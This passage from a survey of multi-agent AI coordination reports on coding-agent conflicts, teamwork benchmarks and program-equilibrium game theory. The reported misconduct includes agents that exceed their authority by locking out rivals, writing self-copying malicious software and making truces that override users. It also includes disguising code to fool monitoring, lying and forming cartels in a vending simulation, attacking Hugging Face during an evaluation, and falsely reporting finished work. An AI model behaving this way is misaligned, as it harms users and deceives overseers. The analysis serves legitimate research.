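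Panda and Reddie trace the models' escalation to their training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats much more than backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others. If the models had simply absorbed this picture, they should also have overestimated their rivals' aggression, but only Gemini clearly did.

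## Coding agents that took each other for saboteurs

None of the leaders in Payne's simulated crisis ever told a rival that an escalation had been an accident. Coding agents got into a similar cycle of retaliation in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, alongside its study of sellers that matched prices, but many of them got out of it by explaining themselves. Each agent had to infer the others' goals to understand why they kept undoing its work.

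### Three orders for one program

Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine ran the Python back end of a service. The researchers told one copy to move the back end to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. No copy knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched the copies for four hours in each episode and ran 120 episodes with each model.

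Only one version of this program could become the live service, so the agents could not divide the work as agents with compatible tasks can. They also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could stop the others' programs or close their accounts.

Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the company cites no specific cases, and that conflicting orders and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. The episodes can therefore show how such a conflict develops but not how often one starts.

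### How each agent made the others look hostile

When the Rust agent installed its version, it replaced whatever was running. Later, another agent replaced the Rust version. Each agent saw finished work disappear, and every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose.

The agents could not tell sabotage from a conflicting order by lost work alone. Their own conduct showed this, since any agent that had reinstalled its version had done to another exactly what it was complaining about, and only to follow its orders. Because the others were copies of the same model, an agent could also have asked what would make it behave that way and probably got the right answer, although assuming that others think as you do is often a mistake in a negotiation.

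The agents protected their own work and disrupted each other's. They repeatedly shut down competing programs, closed accounts and wrote malicious software that copied itself.

Before the Rust agent attacks, the TypeScript agent has only seen its service replaced, which conflicting orders would fully explain. If the Rust agent then starts repeatedly shutting down the TypeScript agent's program, conflicting orders become a weaker explanation, and the TypeScript agent has more reason to be suspicious than the Rust agent had when it began. When the TypeScript agent retaliates, the Rust agent sees evidence of hostility that it lacked at the start.

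Some agents made the attacks harder to interpret by disguising their software as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its Rust service as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. With three agents on the machine, a victim has to work out who attacked it as well as why. It could easily retaliate against an agent that had done nothing and draw that agent into the fight.

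### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In some episodes, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up. Some ended in a truce, which required every agent to agree to a resolution. The remaining episodes never reached a resolution.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. The newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, usually settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

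In some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces, even though they weren't peaceful throughout. It warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks may also resort to force sooner.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes a similar tendency. The model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some cases, its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. So although Mythos 5 made peace most reliably, it was not the most restrained model. An agent that locks others out of a real company's server could do lasting damage before it apologises.

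### Why a note could end the fighting

In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They wrote this down where the others would find it, in text files and commit messages. They also apologised, removed their malicious software and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly by hiding a program.

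Such a note is an intent signal, because nothing forces its writer to stop attacking. But a note about conflicting orders is easier to believe than a state's claim that a nuclear escalation was an accident. Conflicting orders would explain why each rival keeps installing a working service in its own language instead of just breaking things, and sabotage would not. An agent reading the note can also compare the explanation with its own orders, which name a third language. An agent that removes its malicious software gives up a means of attack, and the others can verify that it has done so.

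Anthropic suspects that to resolve such conflicts themselves, agents need to consider what other agents believe and how they will react, and have the judgement to stop and hand over to a human when their instructions are unclear. It blames the worst escalation on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failing to consider the other agents' goals. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 did better because it reasons better about other agents or because Anthropic trained it to cooperate.

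### How much of the conflict was a misreading

The agents correctly saw that others were obstructing their work, but they mistook this for hostility. Even a Rust agent that fully understood the other agents' instructions could not have finished its task while the TypeScript agent kept replacing its service.

An agent could also consider force without thinking badly of the others. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless series of replacements that would make the live service unusable. Its reasoning at that point was based on a real obstruction and did not depend on anyone being a saboteur.

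In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats the experiment as a warning about overeagerness. Anderson expects that more aggressive training could make agents so intent on their goals that subtle mistakes lead to surprising conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative. On this view, improving how agents model their opponents would not be enough to prevent conflict, because an agent might understand its rival and still lock it out.

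The lockouts by Mythos models support Anderson's reading, while the truces support Anthropic's emphasis on understanding the others' goals. Both explanations can be true, since an agent that recognises a conflict of orders will stop fighting only if it is also willing to leave its task unfinished. Researchers could separate the two by telling the agents about all three orders at the start, because misread goals would not explain any sabotage that remained.

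Correcting the misreading doesn't resolve the conflict, but it changes what an agent should do next. Locking out a saboteur protects the users. But if the other agent is only following a different user's instructions, locking it out overrides one user for the benefit of another, and the agents have no authority to make that choice.

### Truces that left users out

Some of the truces had the same flaw. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament that would compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the winner. In one of these, the Rust agent described a contest with a measurable criterion as both principled and self-serving, since Rust would probably win. It warned itself not to appear to be choosing measurements that favored Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the codebase.

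The Rust agent read its rivals well. It found a rule that favoured its own side but that they would accept as neutral, and it considered how they would interpret its motives for proposing it. But *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a deal they had no part in. The truces in which agents stopped and called for a human left open which users would get what they had asked for.

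The same essay argues that the remedy must be rules that the agents can't renegotiate. A coordinator with real authority could have picked one language before work began, and agents without administrator rights could not have closed each other's accounts. Telling one agent that it is in charge isn't enough. In another of Anthropic's experiments, where teams of agents built a computer game, naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

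Milder conflicts between users' orders also cause problems, and not only for Claude models. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users shared a resource, such as a budget. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the task, agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

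The remedies varied too. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Paliskara and colleagues kept agents from placing group orders until the agents had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. Some agents had apparently acted without reading messages they had already received.

### When the mistake is too much trust

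The coding agents suspected others too readily. Anthropic ran another experiment to test for the opposite mistake, trusting too readily. An agent called the listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four simple scripts, called scouts, each reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. The researchers never warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

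Here the models had to infer the scout's intention, meaning its rule for reporting. Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies. One trusted every report, and the other ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it enough to identify it. Newer models came closer to the second strategy. As the scout lied more often in the routing task, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

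The listener's error could not compound as the coding agents' did. A scripted scout lies at the same rate whether or not anyone believes it, so misplaced trust leads the listener to make some bad decisions but doesn't make the scout lie more. A coding agent that wrongly suspects its neighbour and acts on the suspicion gives the neighbour a reason to become hostile.

It might seem that developers should simply make agents more suspicious in general, or less. A calculation shows why neither works. Suppose a liar's report contradicts two other scouts half the time, while an honest scout's report does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each contradiction then multiplies the odds that a scout is a liar by ten. Leaving aside the reports that agree, the listener's belief changes like this:

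| Belief at the start that a scout is a liar | After one contradiction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 25% | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |

The more suspicious listener identifies the liar sooner because there is a liar and the contradictions expose it. This is valuable when the listener has only ten to fifteen decisions to make. Two coding agents that began with the same beliefs about sabotage, 1% and 25%, would still hold them after any number of losses if a conflicting order explained the losses equally well. The extra suspicion harms the coding agent because there was no saboteur at the start, and the losses alone can't correct the belief.

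Anthropic makes a similar point by comparing the scouts with a third experiment, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have reversed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

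A group that distrusts anyone who disagrees with the majority will resist a lying scout, but it will also dismiss the one member who knows the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that turning a single dial between trust and suspicion would fix one failure and aggravate the other. An agent can do better by looking at the kind of disagreement. The lying scout disputes facts that others have seen for themselves, whereas the dissenting group member adds a fact that nobody else has. (Trust isn't the only obstacle for such a group, since the member may never mention the fact.)

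Evidence from outside these experiments suggests that agents make errors in both directions. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation and reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. These agents were probably easy to persuade, because an agent was unlikely to find the others' messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

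According to Anderson, some Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this partly to training the models to resist exploitation by hostile agents and partly to training them on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the newer Opus 5 broke truces in a vending simulation. Truces between coding agents are therefore weak evidence that agents will keep truces when they compete for profit.

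People have institutions that let them trust some sources more than others. Anthropic's examples are reputation, which discourages deception, and courts, which give less weight to testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents don't yet have equivalents, so a coding agent that has kept every truce gains little from its record if the next agent it meets can't look it up.

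## Coding teammates that tell each other their plans

Notes ended many fights between Anthropic's coding agents, but those notes had to explain orders that could not all be carried out. Agents with compatible tasks should find signalling easier. Unlike the leaders in the nuclear simulation, they have no motive to lie, so an agent should be able to learn what changes its partner intends to make just by being told.

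Even an honest message about an agent's plan can fail at four points. Suppose agent A is about to rename a function that agent B's code will use. A has to send the new name before B writes that code. B has to understand the message as A meant it, and trust it enough to use a name that doesn't exist yet in B's own copy of the code. A then has to rename the function as planned.

### Two features in one codebase

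*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such signals with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. For example, one agent might make a program keep images editable after saving them, while the other makes it back up any file before overwriting it. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, sees only its own assignment and can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

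The researchers had written a joint solution for every group of features, so the two assignments were always compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflicted when merged, so agents usually had to coordinate.

| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
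| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Pairs did worse than single agents, and sending messages made no detectable difference. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents, so it's unlikely that dividing the work was hard for everyone. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

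### What the messages achieved

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions. With an ordinary merge, they raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%. But when an ordinary merge failed, the researchers tried a merge that keeps both agents' lines, and then a small model trained to resolve simple conflicts. With these steps, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 28% of the time with or without messages. So the messages mostly helped agents avoid conflicting edits, which software could fix afterwards.

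The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told agents to coordinate by exact file and line number and to send a status report before finishing. An agent that followed them would naturally write more about where it was working than about what its code would do. Khatua and colleagues added these instructions to fix failures in earlier trials, but report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains.

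To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause. They attributed 26% to communication, mostly because of what agents sent or failed to send. In one run, an agent asked which of several approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both carried on with their own assumptions. Other agents sent vague messages, or sent them too late to affect the partner's work. Some repeated themselves, as one model's agents did in 37% of their conversations.

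Another 32% were failures of commitment, or keeping to the plan. One agent promised to add two settings to a piece of code and later reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one. Its partner could not have checked because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. This category also includes agents that never made their promises checkable, so broken promises probably account for less than 32%. When GPT-5 classified all the failed runs by their main symptom, it attributed only 3.7% to a broken commitment.

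The largest group, 42%, were failures of expectation, in which an agent had clearly stated its plan and its partner acted as if it hadn't. In one run, agent A warned agent B not to add A's data type to B's copy because the two versions would clash. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's type. B's version left out the curly braces that A's tests required, and the merge kept B's version.

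An agent that ignores a plan may have misread it or not relied on it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that agents don't believe what their teammates tell them. Developers train models to look for evidence and to be wary of claims they can't verify. If agent A reports a new function at line 50, agent B may look for it in its own copy of the code, find nothing, and write its code as if the function didn't exist. Researchers could test this by asking B to write down A's plan before coding. If B described the plan correctly and then ignored it, misreading would not explain the failure.

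### From message to failed merge

In one failed run, two agents had to extend a function called "groupby" in Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates such as web pages. The function groups items, for example users by state. Agent 1 had to add an option called "case_sensitive", off by default, that makes "CA" and "ca" count as different states. Agent 2 had to add an option called "reverse" that lists the groups in descending order.

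Both options belonged in the same short list at the top of the function. The agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, mostly about who would edit which part of lines 1161 to 1230. Agent 2 offered to wait until Agent 1 had finished. Agent 1 then told it to insert "reverse" immediately after "case_sensitive". But Agent 2's copy had no "case_sensitive" option, because Agent 1 had added it only to its own. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 added both options. It reported that "case_sensitive" was on by default, and Agent 1 didn't correct it.

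If Agent 2's code matched its report, no simple merge could have worked. Keeping both agents' lines would have defined the same option twice, which Python doesn't allow. Keeping only Agent 2's lines would have put "CA" and "ca" in separate groups and failed Agent 1's tests.

Khatua and colleagues argue that a single message giving the correct default would have prevented the failure. But their paper also reports that Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should match the one in an existing sorting function, and that Agent 2 had reported the wrong value. Each agent had received a message that could have exposed the mistake, so the agents failed at reading messages as well as sending them.

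Agents in successful runs were harder to misread. One offered its partner two complete ways to divide the work, specifying which agent would add each line, and asked it to choose.

### Pairs that get lost in a maze

Pairs of agents do worse than single agents on mazes as well as on code. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each agent in a pair saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked. For comparison, a single agent received both maps.

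Each pair's score was the share of the shortest route it completed, so stopping two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75. Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Both o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but pairs of o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39.

Two copies of Grok 3 went wrong on their first move. They started at (1,1) and had to reach (5,5). The first agent wrote positions as row, then column, without explaining this, and the second wrote them as column, then row. The start and the goal look the same either way, so neither agent noticed the difference. The second agent's map showed a wall directly below the start, which the agent reported as (1,2). The first agent took this to mean the cell to the right of the start, which its own map correctly showed as open. It apologised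 for suggesting a move to the right and agreed to go down, where the wall was.

The failure began when the first agent left out a convention, which led to a misreading much like those of the codes in Hanabi. Lack of trust was not the problem, since the first agent believed its partner's report over its own correct map.

A better first message could prevent much of this. When o3 opened the conversation, it explained its coordinates, listed every cell it could see and asked about the hidden ones. Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took over, and the result still improved substantially. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the vaguer style of the messages before it.

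An agent that can write a clear message may still not send one. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told agents to maximise their group's revenue and let them help each other at no loss to themselves. Yet o3, which did so well in the mazes, achieved only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the communication at a time. They found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models.

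### Telling others what would change the plan

Sometimes an agent needs to tell others more than its next move, because its later moves depend on what they do. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes an MIT Media Lab experiment with Fishbanks, a game in which six companies fish the same ocean. Unlike the coding tasks, this game is a social dilemma. Each agent tried to maximise its own catch over 35 rounds, but the fish run out if every agent does this.

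In one version, agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also described how their decisions would change if conditions changed. Separate software combined these statements and used them to update the guidance each agent received before its next decision. The statements were still only intent signals, because agents were free to act differently.

| | Agents share decisions and reasoning | Agents use a separate coordination layer |
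|---|---|---|
| Fish population after the early collapse | Stuck at 29 | Recovered to 701 |
| Fish caught | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Both groups overfished at first and cut the population from about 2,500 to under 200. Most agents in the first group later fished less, but at different times. Suppose the fish recover only if at least four of the six agents hold back for three rounds in a row. If each agent holds back in a random half of the rounds, any three consecutive rounds have only a 4% chance of meeting that condition. If all six hold back in the same three rounds, the fish recover without anyone having to fish less overall.

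The agents that shared decisions and reasoning described their current choices but not what they would do if the others held back. The failure was therefore partly in what they sent. But the coordination layer changed both what the agents sent and how they received it, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

The protocol also helped when agents had a common interest. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, tested it in a supply-chain game where a small rise in customer demand can lead to larger and larger orders further up the chain. An agent could tell its supplier that it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10%, which helped the supplier tell a temporary spike from a lasting change. Total costs fell from $7,300 to $4,251. These tests used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and only three to five runs per setting. A stronger model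 might need less help to infer the same conditions from its neighbours' reasoning.

### Newer models and better arrangements

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun of the coding tasks with GPT-5.5. The gap between single agents and pairs was five percentage points, down from 20 with GPT-5.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 56% |
| Two equal partners who can share code | 51% |
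| A leader and a member with a shared task list and notes | 61% |

The improvement may not be due entirely to the model, because the partners could now exchange their code through the version-control system Git. The agent program that runs the model also matters. GPT-5.5 scored 56% alone and 42% in pairs when it ran in a different program on a sample of about 50 tasks.

Sharing code caused a new problem. In 32% of the equal partnerships, the agents relied so completely on copying each other's work that both ended up with identical code containing only one of the two assigned features.

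In the third arrangement, the leader combined the finished code, so it didn't have to predict exactly what its partner would write. But appointing a leader wasn't enough by itself, since in the sample these teams solved 31 of 50 tasks with all their tools and only 15 of 46 without the shared notes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench researchers believe that agents need training in collaboration, not just better prompts. The rerun suggests that a better working arrangement can make up for some of the missing training.

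Some newer models coordinate without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated through a shared store of notes in all 50 of their trials, while a high-end Google model never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store. It also mattered whether they checked the store again after their partner had written something.

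A runnable test can help an agent keep to a plan. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), GPT-5.5 agents worked one after the other, and the second often broke the first agent's feature. When the first agent left a test that the second had to keep passing, success rose from 5 to 8 of 14 tasks. All three gains came from tasks where the second agent had previously broken the first agent's feature. On 14 other tasks without this problem, the tests didn't help. Agents that worked at the same time did worse, solving only 2 or 3 of the first 14 tasks.

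*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with rules that software applies. New teams of agents received the working rules that earlier teams had developed, such as having another agent review certain changes. The new teams' programs averaged 25.4% for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also used the rules to assign duties and check the work. The wording was the same in both versions, so the extra gain came from having software apply the rules.

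Du and colleagues also compared pairs with single agents on 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model for both. A single agent solved 26 of the tasks, and ordinary pairs solved fewer. Pairs whose software applied their rules solved 28.

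## Letting agents read each other's source code

Teams of coding agents did better when software applied their working rules than when the rules were only text. Game theorists have studied a stronger arrangement, in which each player hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Such a program is a machine-readable commitment, a rule of conduct that software can check. In this setting, the rule is the player's intention, so the other side can read it instead of inferring it from past moves.

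If A could read B's source code, A could tell before the first move whether B plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. Reading source code also makes cooperation possible in a single round, where a player has no reputation to protect and can't retaliate later.

### Program equilibrium

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit programs to a shared computer, which can run each program and also compare its text with that of the others. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so no player could earn more by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

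Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, they cooperate and earn 3 points each. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B earns 1 point at most. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

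This rule is fragile because it compares text. If B's version contains an extra space or a comment, both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The private codes in Hanabi had a similar problem, since they worked between copies of an agent but not between unfamiliar agents.

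Looser text checks are easy to fool. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He believes the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Running the other program

A program could ignore the wording and run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs try this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that follows two instructions:

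- With a small probability *e*, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

When two of these simulators meet, each run has a chance *e* of ending the chain. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so the two simulators always cooperate, even if their source code differs. The chain averages 1/*e* runs, counting the first, or 20 runs if *e* is 5%. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat.

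A program that always defects gains little against a simulator. It earns 5 points with probability *e* and 1 point otherwise, or 1.2 on average if *e* is 5%. A larger *e* shortens the chain but makes defection more profitable. With the payoffs used here, two simulators are no longer in equilibrium once *e* exceeds one third, because a player could then earn slightly more than 3 points by defecting occasionally.

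With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that each run then starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. If *e* is 5%, that is 1.9, and the tenth level of the tree would contain about 600 runs. They solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go, so that all the branches end together. They also prove that without this shared sequence, simulators cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

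### Proving that the other will cooperate

FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles which one happens. Roughly, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. This is surprising because the condition doesn't seem to imply that a proof exists.

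The argument for two FairBots has three steps:

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true.
2. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it follows directly from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

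A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but the result still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough. It also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with the actions reversed.

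Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot and both have the same limit on proofs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot can't be exploited, so it must defect while the generous-sounding program cooperates and is exploited. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result.

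This table shows what each program does against three simple opponents.

| Program | Itself with an added comment | A program that always defects | A program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares text | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Simulates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability *e* | Cooperates |
| Searches for a proof | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

The simulator and FairBot also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The text-comparing program cooperates with neither of them.

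Both of these programs cooperate with a program that always cooperates, though they could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

An agent that relies on proof search can also misjudge a cooperative program. FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof that the other program will cooperate, but a failed search doesn't show that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. Whether FairBot can find a short enough proof that this program will cooperate with it depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

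### Language models as readers and writers

Language models can read programs without proving anything about them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, and the researchers ran the programs to check the predictions.

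The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with random strings, so it was not just recognising well-known strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that use chance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well read code better. But the test was fairly easy because the opponent never reacted to anything.

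An error rate of 12% need not ruin cooperation. Suppose two players each use a model to read the other's program, and each model mistakes a cooperator for a defector 12% of the time. If each player cooperates unless its model classifies the other as a defector, they average 2.87 points each. A program that always defects would earn more only if the other player's model mistook it for a cooperator at least 47% of the time. The greater danger is that a cheat can search for code that the models misjudge.

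Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, they saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive when it helped.

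Agents of every kind generally scored best against cooperative partners. The deceptive and score-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately, according to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers then simulated populations in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers took over.

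In these repeated games, the programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match. Later programs relied more on the moves played so far, and those for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler, often ending up as versions of tit-for-tat.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent's program was deterministic. It planned to predict the opponent's next step and hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like a simple coin-chasing rule. The finished program used harmless-sounding names but left out the decoy, so a careful reader could have seen the prediction step. The case shows that when code is open, an agent can use its opponent's code to exploit that opponent and can try to make its own code misleading.

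In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents write programs independently, with instructions to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. They therefore avoided the problem with exact text comparison, which allows cooperation only between identical programs. But the instructions also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so some of this cooperation may have come from copying the opponent's moves rather than reading its code.

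### Agents that are not short programs

If B is a neural network, A can't work out B's rule from its huge number of parameters the way it could from a few lines of code, even if B publishes them all.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent's policy as source code. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a program that responds to it, and revises that program based on game scores and tests of whether the code runs properly. This method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Agents in such games benefit when others understand them, so these results don't show how well the method would work with a partner that writes misleading code.

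Another approach is simulation, which only requires running the other program. Cooper and colleagues argue that this makes it more practical than proof for large neural networks. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a third approach that needs even less information, in which each player sees only a single number that measures how similar the two policies are.

Copies of the same language model could recognise each other, but they may still act differently because a model's instructions also affect what it does. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the prompt as the program and the model as the system that interprets it. By that standard, Anthropic's coding agents were running three different programs, because each had instructions to use a different language.

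An agent can also write a short program to make one decision, such as setting a price. The other side can then inspect the program without having to understand the agent. But the agent is committed only as long as the program makes the decision. Kimi K2's agents rewrote their programs after every match, so reading one program revealed little about what the agent would submit next.

### When the code shown is not the code run

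B could publish a cooperative program and secretly run one that defects. Tennenholtz's shared computer prevents this because it runs the same files it compares. Agents on separate machines would need some other way to verify which program each is running, or a third party that enforces their agreement.

Duclaux and colleagues proved how much depends on this. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move it likes. If A and B are cooperating, B can then switch to a program that defects, and A's program will keep cooperating because it sees no difference. B gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In general, the only outcomes that remain are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. (The theorem covers equilibria in which players don't choose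 their programs at random.)

Testing a program has the same weakness if the program can detect the test, because it can then cooperate during the test and defect in the real game. Oesterheld's simulator works only if the other program can't detect whether it is in a simulation.

Programs can sometimes cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that chose among eight programs, each of which received limited information about its opponent. In one version, a program cooperated only if there was at least an 80% probability, given that information, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached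 it. Cooperation required much less information when the threshold was 50%, and full transparency when it was 100%.

These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the researchers blurred the information. The players also had to choose from a fixed list, so nobody could write a new program designed to pass for a cooperative one.

### Threats that the other side can read

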